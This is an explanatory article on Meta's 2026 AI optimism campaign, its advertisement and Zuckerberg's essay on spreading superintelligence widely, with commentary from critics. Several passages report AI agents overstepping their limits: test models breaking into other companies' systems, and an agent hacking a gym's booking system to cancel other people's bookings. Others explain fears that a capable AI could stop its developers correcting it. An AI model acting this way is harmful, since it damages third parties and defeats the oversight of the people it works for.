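# Meta's 2026 advertising campaign for optimism about AI

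## What Meta launched and the dispute over AI it entered

Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released a one-minute advertisement about artificial intelligence, "The future is for everyone", on 23 July 2026. The advertisement opened a campaign for optimism about AI, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, continued in a newspaper article five days later and a 6,500-word essay on 10 August. The campaign entered an argument that had been going on for several years about how dangerous AI is and who should control it. A Meta spokesperson called the other side "AI doomers".

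### The campaign from July to December 2026

Zuckerberg released the film with a short Facebook post saying that Meta wanted to give every person the tools to reach their potential and to spread the benefits of technology to everyone. According to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, a person familiar with the effort confirmed that the film was part of a broader campaign using paid advertising and unpaid press coverage. Hall (2026), in *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo*, reported that the film was running in paid slots and on Meta's own platforms. Reports usually date the launch to Thursday 23 July. A Fox Business report by Sinkewicz (2026), *Zuckerberg says AI should empower people, not replace them*, is time-stamped 10:45 the evening before, so the announcement may have reached the press a few hours earlier.

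Press reports differ on who used which words. In *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI*, Engadget quoted the spokesperson, who presented the film as the start of an effort to offer an alternative to "AI doomers" and to "those who have sketched out a dystopian vision". Engadget itself used "anti-doomer" in the line under its headline. Neither term appears in the script as Axios quoted it. The script also names no rival company, and the narrator disagrees only with "some people", who expect AI to make us less connected and to leave us behind. Sinkewicz credited the word "dystopian" to Zuckerberg, but it does not appear in the sentences that other reporters quoted from Zuckerberg's post.

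Denise Moreno, Meta's chief marketing officer, made the case more gently on LinkedIn. She wrote that talk about AI ran "from existential dread to utopian visions", and that the noise made it easy to feel that the future held less connection and less control over one's own life. She said Meta believed AI would let people do more of what they love. Engadget noted that she had limited comments on the post.

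The newspaper article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), appeared as an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. In it, Zuckerberg asked whether everyone or only a few institutions would have access to superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best human abilities across most fields. He acknowledged significant risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He argued that wide access to powerful systems would help against cyberattacks, while governments and other institutions would need to coordinate against biological threats.

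Zuckerberg also gave the New York Times an interview that week, and The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026) lists an open letter as part of the same effort. Knapp (2026) summarised the interview in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*. In it, Zuckerberg complained that the talk from other labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that the debate needed voices of realism, but he again named no company.

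Besides gloom about AI, Zuckerberg's article also targeted the concentration of AI in a few companies. In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) compared it with recent manifestos by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and found Zuckerberg broadly on Nadella's side. Nadella and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, had both warned that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not be trusted with the power they were gathering. This complaint is separate from the one about gloom, since a person may think AI extremely dangerous and for that reason not want three companies to control it.

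The essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August, as Meta released its latest model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Zuckerberg reused much of the article's wording and added a long argument about safety, that many people and firms with comparable AI will check one another. Though the essay argues against doom, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) took its main point to be a warning that the biggest risk from AI is one entity with too much control. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta would resume releasing some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He calls them "open source", as much of the industry does, though in its stricter sense the term requires more than the parameters. He also introduced a Future Is For Everyone Fund for the places where Meta builds data centres.

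Much of the argument that Meta advertised in 2026 had appeared in its *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025. In it, Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", Meta's name for superintelligence that each user directs. He also accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

Meta appears to have released no second film or essay under the slogan by early December, but it used the wording in its product launches. On 8 September it released Muse, an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for its user, such as booking or buying. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) described it as "Built for Everyone", and Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (2026) reported that it was free, both as an app and as a chatbot. The writer Dan Gardner (2026) posted on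 14 September that he had just seen the original film and found it "gobsmacking" for Meta to ask for trust in AI on the basis of Facebook. In October, Zuckerberg still described the company's aim as "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone" in Meta's third-quarter results (2026).

### What people mean by "doomer"

"Doomer" is a mostly dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Some people also use it for anyone who warns of serious harm from AI, which groups together at least three largely unrelated warnings.

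The gravest concern is that people will lose control of AI, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Developers train a modern system on examples and rewards rather than writing out its goals line by line, so it may end up pursuing something they did not intend. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment failures in a weak system are a nuisance that its developers can correct. But a system more capable than any person might be able to stop its developers from correcting it, and this is what the people most worried about extinction fear.

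Some of the people who build AI have given this warning themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories did not agree on what to do next, and most of the companies kept building AI. Others want to halt development, including Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Responding to Zuckerberg's essay in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), Aguirre called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to pause advanced AI development while keeping AI tools that people can control.

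Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system that is working as intended to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Training a model to follow its user more faithfully does not prevent this and could make it worse. The usual remedies are limits on what a model will do and on who can get it. Open-weight release weakens both, because a developer cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. In the essay, Zuckerberg urges extreme care about such limits because he says they lead to centralisation, so the dispute over misuse is largely about access.

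AI could also cause job losses, loneliness and dependence on machines through ordinary use by people who mean no harm. People can worry about these harms or about extinction without worrying about both. An economist, for example, can expect mass layoffs and find talk of extinction absurd. The remedies for these harms lie in labour policy, taxation and product design, and alignment research has little to offer on most of them.

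The parts of Meta's campaign respond to different warnings about AI. The film addresses only the social ones, about connection and being left behind. The spokesperson's word "doomers" suggests fears of extinction, which the script as quoted does not mention. Zuckerberg turns to that subject only in the essay, where he lists job displacement, misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and human control over superintelligence among the concerns Meta is working on. Those concerns would make him a "doomer" too under the loosest definition of the word, but he disputes the remedy, especially the idea that a few careful companies should keep the strongest systems to themselves.

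Zuckerberg did not name his targets. TNW's *Mark Zuckerberg launches an AI-optimism campaign, and a jab at the doomers* identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had emphasized warnings about job losses and AI-driven cyberattacks. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, also read the essay as a challenge to a vision that the two companies promote. This reading is plausible, though neither warning that TNW mentions is about extinction.

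Others reject the darkest predictions about AI more flatly. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has called them "complete nonsense", TNW reported. Most AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips, and Huang will sell more of them if he is right and the public believes him, though that doesn't make him wrong. The same article cites the head of the staffing company Adecco, who argues that AI is changing jobs rather than destroying them.

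Zuckerberg is similarly suspicious of the labs that warn about AI. He writes in the essay that he does not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have developers who worry about safety at the front. One of the field's oldest disagreements is over whether this is a good reason or just a convenient one, and it divides even people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. Griffin and Wagner group Zuckerberg's essay with his rivals' manifestos, in which AI executives set out their company's position and argue for the future that suits it.

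### Meta's business and its spending on AI

Meta took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $59.4 billion, or 98%, from advertising, according to its second-quarter results (2026). An average of 3.6 billion people a day used its apps in June. Most of them pay nothing, and a free AI product that reaches billions would fit the same business model. Axios found the emphasis on wide access notable because several of the largest AI companies were leaning towards enterprise customers, businesses that pay for AI to use in their own work. In the essay, Zuckerberg presents this commercial difference as a moral one, arguing that labs which build for companies and governments will shift power towards institutions, while Meta will shift it towards individuals.

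The contrast is real but less sharp than he suggests. OpenAI and Google also offer free chatbots to the public, and Meta also wants paying customers. Two weeks before the film, it launched a model with a paid tier for developers, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*. Six days after the film, Zuckerberg told investors that AI was opening the door to "entirely new enterprise opportunities". Even the essay pairs its promise of free access with an auction for users who want to buy more computing power.

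Meta was also behind the leading AI labs when it started the campaign. In October it described Muse Wonder as its "first frontier model", a term for a model that ranks among the most capable in existence. This implies that Meta had no such model in July, when it began telling the public that its approach was better than that of the leading labs.

Meta is spending heavily to catch up. The table gives its figures in billions of dollars. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which for Meta now largely means data centres and the chips inside them. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after that spending.

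| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

AI only partly explains Meta's results. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the latest drop in operating income to a $10 billion settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Without the settlement, operating income would have been $22.9 billion. The AI investment shows more clearly in Meta's spending and borrowing. Capital expenditure took more than half of revenue in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and Meta raised almost $25 billion in long-term debt in the second. The company expects to invest between $135 billion and $145 billion over the full year. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global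 analyst cited by Gerut, put the consensus forecast at about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 level, and expected the technology industry to spend $790 billion on infrastructure. Meta's share of that would be a little under a fifth. To keep funding its investment, Meta plans to shift money away from its loss-making virtual-reality division and create a new class of stock.

Spending on this scale gives Meta a practical stake in how the public feels about AI. It needs billions of people to use its agents and towns to accept its data centres, at a time when communities across the United States have rallied against them, as the Washington Examiner noted. The campaign probably costs little compared with the construction. Meta reports a single figure for all its marketing and sales, which was $3.4 billion in the quarter before the film appeared, about a ninth of its capital expenditure in the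 same period.

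## The one-minute film

Meta's in-house creative team produced the film, according to the trade site The Stable, and a Meta employee read the narration, according to Communicate's *Meta launches new campaign positioning AI as a tool for human connection*. Neither report names a director or an outside agency. Meta paid to show the film on social media, ordinary television and internet-connected TV. Most reports give its length as one minute, but Communicate gives 45 seconds, so there may also be a shorter cut.

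### What viewers see and hear

The film is a montage of people enjoying themselves. Engadget describes a crowd walking, people smiling and a couple dancing, followed by somebody scrolling through Facebook, then the Instagram logo and a WhatsApp chat. *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also mentions concerts, snowboarding, children laughing, and the basketball player Jalen Brunson and the New York Knicks. Zuckerberg's profile picture appears too, which Jane Burhop of the agency Common Ventures called "narcissistic" in AdNews' *Meta's 'The future is for everyone'* (2026).

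AI appears twice, both times briefly. The name of Muse Spark, Meta's latest AI model at the time, is visible on a laptop screen, and a moment later the film shows the interface of Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera in the frame, then dominate the last 15 seconds. They include frames that carry Kylie Jenner's brand, and a few shots were filmed with a pair of Oakley Meta glasses, from the wearer's point of view. A quarter of the film is therefore close to an ordinary advertisement for eyewear.

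A man speaks over these pictures while David Bowie's song "Five Years" plays. He disagrees with "some people" who expect AI to make us less connected and leave us behind. He says Meta bet on people when it connected viewers to friends they had lost touch with, and again when it connected them to "the ones who couldn't be near". He says the company is now doubling down, "22 years and 3.5 billion people later", because technology will change but "our intention behind it never will". Critics may call Meta optimists, dreamers or "whatever the hell you want", he says, but Meta is betting on people, "and we like those odds".

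### The argument in the script

The script is an argument from Meta's record, and most of its steps have little behind them except the narrator's confidence.

| Step | What the film offers for it |
|---|---|
| Some people expect AI to disconnect us and leave us behind | No names, quotations or reasons |
| They are wrong | A statement of disagreement |
| Meta's earlier technology connected people | Pictures of the apps, 22 years in business and 3.5 billion users |
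| Meta's intention has not changed and never will | The narrator's word |
| So people can trust Meta with AI | An unstated assumption that AI resembles the earlier apps |

The claim about the past has the best support. Facebook opened in 2004, 22 years before the film, and 3.5 billion is close to the number of daily users Meta reported for June. Plenty of those people have found an old friend on Facebook or kept up with a distant relative on WhatsApp. But the number of users doesn't show whether the apps have done them good overall. Gardner argued that Meta had promised social media would bring peace and harmony, and that it had instead produced division, fraud, invasions of privacy and ruined childhoods. Hall thought the approach could seem insincere after Meta's recent court defeats over social media addiction and child safety, which the company planned to appeal.

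Viewers cannot check whether Meta's intention has stayed the same. Even if it has, a company with good intentions can still build something harmful.

The argument depends most on AI being similar enough to Facebook that Facebook's record can be applied to it. Mara Einstein, a professor of media studies at Queens College in New York, told Osmonbekov that AI is not the same as the versions of social media that Meta used to connect people in the past. WhatsApp carries messages between two people, whereas a chatbot writes the replies itself, so the user may be the only person in the conversation. AI could still help people keep in touch, for instance by translating a message to a relative or arranging a visit. A film could show that in a few seconds, but reporters mention no such scene in Meta's.

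The narrator's examples also address only one of the two fears he raises. Finding a lost friend has no bearing on whether AI will leave anyone behind. The film responds to that fear with its slogan, in which "for everyone" is most naturally a promise of access. Vinne Schifferstein Vidal, co-founder of the agency MC&V, told AdNews that technology can be available to everyone without everyone sharing in its value or power. She said Meta could credibly claim enormous reach but had yet to prove "that reach and democratisation are the same thing". In the Facebook post that accompanied the film, Zuckerberg went further and spoke of making sure that everyone gets the benefits, but he did not explain how. Employees are an awkward case for this promise. Tech Brew's *Meta’s AI optimism, with a huge asterisk* pointed out that Meta had told staff in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs to offset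 its AI spending.

It is also unclear who holds the view that the narrator rejects. TNW guessed Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits the fear of being left behind at work better than the fear of losing touch. Even on jobs, the heads of both companies had moved towards Meta's position before the film appeared. Meta did not name its opponents, so it did not have to quote what they were saying by July. Osmonbekov reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "delighted" to have been wrong about how soon AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that if AI automates most of a job, the remaining part may expand to fill the worker's time.

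"Betting" is an odd word to use in a reassuring message, because a bet can lose. The narrator likes the odds, but he does not mention who would be harmed if the bet went wrong. In MediaPost's *Spin Fast And Synthesize Things* (2026), the columnist Joe Mandese wrote that Meta was "the last company I want gambling on my AI future", judging by its social media winnings.

### How little AI the film contains

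Engadget's main criticism was that a commercial for Meta's AI efforts features "very little AI". Meta had spent the previous year filling Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp with AI features, yet none is visible when the apps appear. There is no reference to AI in the footage from the smart glasses either. Muse Spark and Meta AI appear briefly, but the film doesn't show what anyone might do with them. Engadget's reporter could not tell whether the smiling and dancing people were supposed to be benefiting from AI.

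This is slightly harsh, since Meta markets the glasses as "AI glasses", but few viewers would know that from seeing somebody wear a pair. The criticism also applies to the film's argument. Pictures of people together could support the claim that AI will not disconnect us only if AI helped bring them together, and nothing in the reported shots suggests that it did. Communicate described the campaign as presenting AI as "a practical everyday tool" for creativity, productivity and communication. Meta may have intended this, but reporters who listed the shots did not mention anyone using AI for any of these things.

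Meta's communications team had described the campaign as "beginning to articulate" an optimistic vision, and Engadget's reporter replied that Meta should have worked out its vision before investing many billions of dollars. The article compared Zuckerberg's vagueness about AI with his earlier enthusiasm for the metaverse, a shared virtual world that he once expected to succeed the mobile internet. The film is weak evidence that Meta lacked a worked-out vision. An advertiser can leave a detailed plan out of a commercial, and Zuckerberg published 6,500 words on the subject less than three weeks later.

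There are sensible reasons for leaving the details out of a one-minute television film. This is a brand film, which is meant to change how people feel about a company and leaves most of the selling to other advertisements. Schifferstein Vidal told AdNews that Meta was selling "an emotional relationship with the future" rather than a particular product. In her view, the film makes the future feel reassuring by presenting AI as an invisible layer beneath everyday life, but this also hides who controls the technology and whom it may displace. A demonstration would also have dated quickly, because Meta put Muse Spark on the laptop in July and was promoting Muse Wonder by October.

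Advertisements that do show people using AI can also draw criticism. In *We Are Living in a Golden Era of Stupid Tech Advertisements*, Cole (2026) described an OpenAI commercial from November in which office workers use a chatbot to finish reports they have put off, and nobody checks its work. "It's grim," she wrote. She also criticized Meta's film as part of the same run of misjudged technology advertising, but her complaint about OpenAI's commercial suggests that showing more AI would not have been enough to win over Meta's critics.

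### Nostalgia as a technique

The film relies on nostalgia instead of AI. Jannine Lasaleta, who studies nostalgia and consumer behaviour at Yeshiva University, told Osmonbekov that people tend to think of AI as artificial and unreal. Nostalgia can counter that impression by making the experience feel more genuine and human, even if the underlying product is AI. Lasaleta called it "a really clever and reliable way" to promote social connection and remind people that they have used Meta's platforms for years. Younger AI companies could not easily copy this approach, because few viewers associate old friendships with a chatbot.

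Ana Babic Rosario, a marketing professor at the University of Denver, described much the same mechanism but was less admiring. She thought Meta was inviting people to judge AI by the company's original identity, from when Facebook promised to connect friends and family, and to overlook its more recent reputation. In her view the nostalgia "shifts attention away from more contentious conversations". Einstein similarly complained that the film shows people having a great time but does not tell viewers what they want to know, which is how AI will affect them once Meta has built it into the platforms they use. Lasaleta and Rosario could both be right, since nostalgia may make people feel better about AI partly by giving them something else to think about.

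The nostalgia also depends on viewers having fond memories. Tech Brew noted that Meta came 96th out of 100 in a 2026 reputation poll. Mel Hay, an account director at the agency The Digital Picnic, told AdNews that Meta was betting on nearly 20 years of "goodwill" instead of a single new capability, and doubted that goodwill was the right word. Adrian Elton, who runs an independent creative business, thought Meta was betting on people to look past Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The nostalgia may still work despite Meta's poor reputation, because people can dislike the company and still treasure the photographs they keep on Instagram, and the film appeals to that attachment.

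Advertising professionals disagreed about the film's craft. Dan Stephens, creative director at the agency SOLVD, told AdNews that the music, narration and imagery together did "genuine emotional work", and that the defiant "whatever the hell you want" gave the film personality. But Stephens found it flat on accountability and called it "persuasive craft, not persuasive substance". Burhop heard a "tinny, generated-sounding voiceover", though a human employee had narrated the film.

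Burhop also thought Meta was trying to make today's version of Apple's "1984", a commercial in which a runner hurls a hammer at a dictator's giant screen and frees the crowd watching it. Apple was then challenging IBM, a much larger company. It is harder for Meta to present itself as a challenger when it has 3.5 billion users, especially with its chief executive's face on the screen.

Sam Boyd, creative strategy lead at the agency BCM, acknowledged that the brief would have been hard for anyone. He compared the film with the "we're all in it together" films of the Covid pandemic and wondered whether Meta had made it for a few people at the top of the company. Hall was milder, writing that AI's impact is so uncertain that an optimistic approach is "as good a one as any", and that people might accept the message if Meta spread it widely enough. Four days later, on the same trade site, Foster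 (2026) hinted with heavy sarcasm in *Meta’s latest is an AI con* that the point was to make technology executives richer.

These opinions come from a small group and do not measure how the public responded. Several of the people AdNews quoted work for agencies, and Meta made the film in-house instead of hiring one.

Schifferstein Vidal's most serious objection was that Meta had reframed the debate about AI as a choice between pessimism and progress, and that the narration implies that people who warn about the risks simply lack optimism. Many of these people have practical concerns about jobs, copyright, data and misinformation, which a person can hold while believing in AI's potential. AdNews noted that Anthropic had released a film meant to address such concerns only weeks earlier.

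Meta launched the film in the same month that it removed its Muse Image feature after a backlash, according to The Stable. The feature had let anyone tag an Instagram account and generate pictures of the owner without consent or notification, as Boyd recalled, and Meta had enrolled users automatically. Somebody who complained about it might have been hopeful about AI and objected only to strangers making pictures of them. Meta acted on that practical objection, but in the film it answered worries about AI with a call for optimism.

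### The dispute over "Five Years"

The film's use of David Bowie's "Five Years" also caused an argument. The song opens his 1972 album *The Rise and Fall of Ziggy Stardust and the Spiders from Mars*. In it, a weeping newsreader announces that Earth is dying and has five years left, and the singer looks around at everything he is about to lose. Auralcrave's *Why Meta Used David Bowie’s “Five Years”* connects the story with the fear of nuclear war in the early 1970s, though the lyrics give no cause for the disaster.

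The extract in the film starts just after the newsreader's announcement. In the lines that Auralcrave lists, the singer notices telephones, favourite tunes, toys and television sets, and complains that his brain is as full as a warehouse. He then turns to the people around him, fat and skinny, tall and short, and ends with "I never thought I'd need so many people". In the song, he has just learned that all these people are going to die, but these lines don't mention the end of the world, and on their own they suit a film about betting on people very well.

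Stephens called the song an odd choice of soundtrack and a "countdown to human extinction". The choice is even odder because Meta's spokesperson had presented the film as an alternative to "AI doomers", some of whom fear human extinction. Cole also singled out the song for criticism in December.

Before Meta, OpenAI had also annoyed people with its choice of music. In April, a writer for Mother Jones (2026) described the shock of hearing "Fool", a Perfume Genius song about the relationship between gay men and straight culture, in a ChatGPT advertisement. The writer found it unsettling that OpenAI had used something so personal to sell a chatbot. Meta's critics also complain that the story in "Five Years" contradicts the film's message.

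Bowie died in 2016, and his estate sold its publishing rights to his songs to Warner Chappell Music in 2022. An advertiser normally needs separate licences for a song's composition and its recording. Coverage of the film has not identified who approved Meta's use of either.

Some commentators defended the choice. Schifferstein Vidal thought the tension between the song and the pictures added depth to a film that might otherwise feel "overly polished and uncomplicated". In Auralcrave's more sympathetic reading of Meta's purpose, the singer responds to disaster by discovering how much he needs other people, and Meta wants to reassure viewers that human connection will survive AI.

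Auralcrave reported that when Wired asked about the soundtrack, the Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan defended it by citing an interview Bowie gave to the music paper NME in July 1972. In the interview, Bowie said that people were terribly serious and scared of the future, and that he would like to turn the feeling "into a wave of optimism". He also expected the future to be "unbelievably technological".

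The quotation fits Meta's purpose well, though it doesn't show whether anyone at Meta had the interview in mind when choosing the song. Bowie also explained how he hoped to produce the optimism: "If I can mock something and deride it, one isn't so scared of it." He described the frightening future in the song's opening verse, which Meta left out. The film's narrator takes a jab at people who worry about the future but doesn't joke about the future itself.

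## Zuckerberg's essay: why giving everyone superintelligence is said to be safe

In his essay, Zuckerberg argues against the fears about AI that Meta's film answered with pictures of people enjoying themselves. He wants to make AI safer by giving it to everyone, whereas companies that warn about AI usually want to test the strongest systems and restrict who can use them. He calls the principle behind his approach the balance of power, a phrase that the trade site PPC Land counted 23 times in the essay.

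### The argument from conflicting values

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg starts from the fact that people disagree about what makes a good life. He argues that no technology can serve opposing interests at once, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values and could not be benevolent to everyone. If a few individuals, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, or if the AI itself did, everyone else would be worse off. But people with similar power, he says, compete and keep one another in check, as in markets and democracies. He concludes that it is safest to distribute superintelligence widely.

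People do disagree, but "benevolent to everyone" is a very high standard. Courts also favour some values over others, and most people would rather live with courts than without them. A single superintelligence might frustrate many people's wishes and still leave them alive, free and prosperous, which would be far better than the outcomes people fear. Brandtzaeg (2026), a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, says in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that such a system would create extraordinary possibilities for authoritarian control. That is a stronger reason to reject it, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines benevolence.

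Conflicting values are also relevant to only half of the alignment problem, the question of whose goals an AI should serve. The other half is getting a system to pursue any chosen goal reliably. A person alone on an island with a superintelligence would have nobody to disagree with but could still lose control of it. If developers cannot solve this second half, wide distribution will produce many unreliable systems instead of one.

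In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the columnist Casey Newton called this the most worrying part of the essay. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who has power, when it should be about whether people can control the systems they build. Zuckerberg did tell Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were talking about. But he also addresses loss of control in the essay, calling it the "ultimate question". His answer is again that many agents should serve many people and check one another, so that no single AI can take over.

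This answer works only if people control their agents. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that AI models under test, including one of Meta's, had broken into other companies' systems at least three times in the weeks before the essay appeared. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute pointed to these incidents and asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something far smarter and more capable. If nobody can, agents might still hold one another back, but people would have little say in the outcome.

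The balance of power would give some protection if failures were rare and scattered, because billions of loyal agents would face only a few rogue ones. It would give much less if all the agents had the same fault, which is likely when they are copies of one model. Zuckerberg suggests that several leading labs, whose models have different values, could also check each other. This would help, because different models would probably fail in different ways. But it is hard to reconcile with his demand a few lines later that an agent should share its user's values and not its maker's.

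### The lawyer and the business

Zuckerberg supports the argument with three thought experiments, about law, cybersecurity and business. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford better representation. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to fix weaknesses and all systems would become safer. A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all others, while a market full of such businesses would be more dynamic and share its gains more widely.

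Zuckerberg repeatedly compares a monopoly with universal access, which easily looks better. He leaves out the case in which everyone has some AI and a few have much more. That case is the most likely, and Meta's own plan would produce it by offering a free version and auctioning extra computing power to those who want to pay. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, objected that an auction gives computing power to whoever pays most, which is not the same as directing it to what people "collectively find most valuable", as Zuckerberg put it. Daly added that the wealthy will get more intelligence if it is scarce enough to auction, and that there will be nothing to auction if it becomes abundant.

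How much this matters in court depends on whether extra computing power keeps helping. A dispute over a rental deposit may involve a lease, some photographs and a few messages. A good free agent could find everything useful in them, and a landlord who bought a thousand times as much computing power would gain little. Free agents could do real good in such cases, because many tenants now have no lawyer. But in a patent dispute with millions of documents, the richer side could keep finding new arguments long after the free agent had used up its allowance.

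Daly also doubts that equally good lawyers would make courts fairer. Outcomes would still depend on evidence and money, and a machine can file motions and demand documents without end, so the result could be "automated attrition instead of justice". Courts could limit what each side may file, but then the rules, rather than the balance between the lawyers, would be protecting the weaker side.

In Zuckerberg's example, two superintelligent lawyers produce a fair result only because a judge with authority over both hears the case and somebody enforces the verdict. Democratic institutions, which he also cites as a model, work similarly. A constitution balances the branches of government by giving them legal powers over one another, such as a legislature's power to refuse money or a court's power to strike down a law. Zuckerberg says little about what would provide such authority and enforcement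 among billions of agents.

Equal access to AI would leave other inequalities between businesses in place. If a village bakery and a supermarket chain had the same superintelligence, the chain would still have the warehouses, the customer data and the capital. Those assets might even become more decisive, because the bakery could no longer win by being cleverer. When Zuckerberg made an earlier version of this argument in 2025, Steven Adler, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in remarks quoted by Futurism that "everyone" includes business owners, who will choose to automate other people's work if they can. Zuckerberg expects new inventions to create enough jobs to make up for this.

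Even perfectly equal agents could harm third parties. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his AI agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent served his stated goal very well by hacking the gym's booking system and cancelling other people's reservations. If the other members had also had agents, those agents might have protected their reservations or cancelled his in return. A booking system that no agent could tamper with would have been a better solution than either.

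Many people would not have an agent at all. Roy Austin, Meta's vice-president of civil rights until March 2025, found the essay's vision appealing at first glance, but pointed out in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt made the same point about Southeast Asia, where electricity, data centres and digital skills vary enormously between countries. They added that an AI system people can use may still reflect the languages and priorities of the society that built it. Someone without an agent can't check anybody who has one, so the argument is weakest for the people who most need protection, though this is not a reason to keep AI from those who could have it.

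### Control over the system that everyone shares

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who agree that AI should be spread widely. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, published a reply on the same day as the essay. According to Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with the help of an AI model, Goertzel shared Zuckerberg's goal but argued that users can have equal power relative to one another without having any power over the system itself. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's machines and under Meta's licences, users get only equality with one another.

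Brandtzaeg described the result as an "illusion of decentralization", because the companies that own the data centres would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Daly made a similar point: "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." Trajano and Luyt wrote that Meta could expand its users' abilities and strengthen its own position at the same time.

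Zuckerberg's best answer is open-weight release. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it if Meta raises its prices or changes its rules, and they can modify it without asking. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, though he also called him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day". Lane thinks shared access is important protection when people can use AI to hack voting systems and benefits infrastructure. But he wants as much competition as possible, and said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

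Open models give people independence but not equal strength, because what they can run depends on their hardware. Muse Glimmer, the model Meta released with the essay, can run on a personal computer, but a company with a data centre can run far larger models or thousands of copies of the same one. Zuckerberg's argument depends on many people having AI of comparable strength, which would require comparable hardware as well as free models.

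Elected governments are another check on powerful companies. Austin asked how Zuckerberg's talk of a balance of power fits with Meta spending tens of millions of dollars to oppose candidates who want reasonable AI regulation. Zuckerberg wants limits on state power and says that people check businesses as well as governments, but in the essay he asks government mainly to help build infrastructure, protect critical systems and avoid slowing American companies down. Daly listed options that would spread power without creating one central AI, including independent audits, liability for harm and public research. These would also constrain Meta, which Daly suspects is why Zuckerberg left them out.

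### Defence in software and in biology

The case for wide access is strongest in cybersecurity. An AI system that can find a weakness in a program can help an attacker exploit it or help the owner fix it, but the owner has some advantages. Programmers can run the AI on their own code before they release it, with full knowledge of how the code works. When they find a flaw, they can send the repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Zuckerberg writes that open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its faults, and that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had recently used openly available models to patch vulnerabilities. He expects the defenders' advantage to become decisive when AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

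Getting there is difficult because, as Daly objects, attackers pick the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. Suppose an organisation runs 100 systems and has a 99% chance of repairing each one before an attack, independently of the others. The chance that it repairs all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an attacker who can try every system will find a way in about 63% of the time. Better AI can raise the 99%, but a small clinic with old equipment and nobody to install updates will lag behind a bank, and attackers will have the new tools on the same day as defenders.

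Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, because his near-term plans rely on unequal access. He proposes that labs share unfinished versions of new models with the government, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished ones. He writes that defenders must "always have a greater balance of power and resources", and that police and armed forces will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. This is all sensible, but it differs from the thought experiment, in which everyone has the same cybersecurity superintelligence. His plan relies on giving defenders more power and resources than attackers, so somebody has to decide who counts as a defender.

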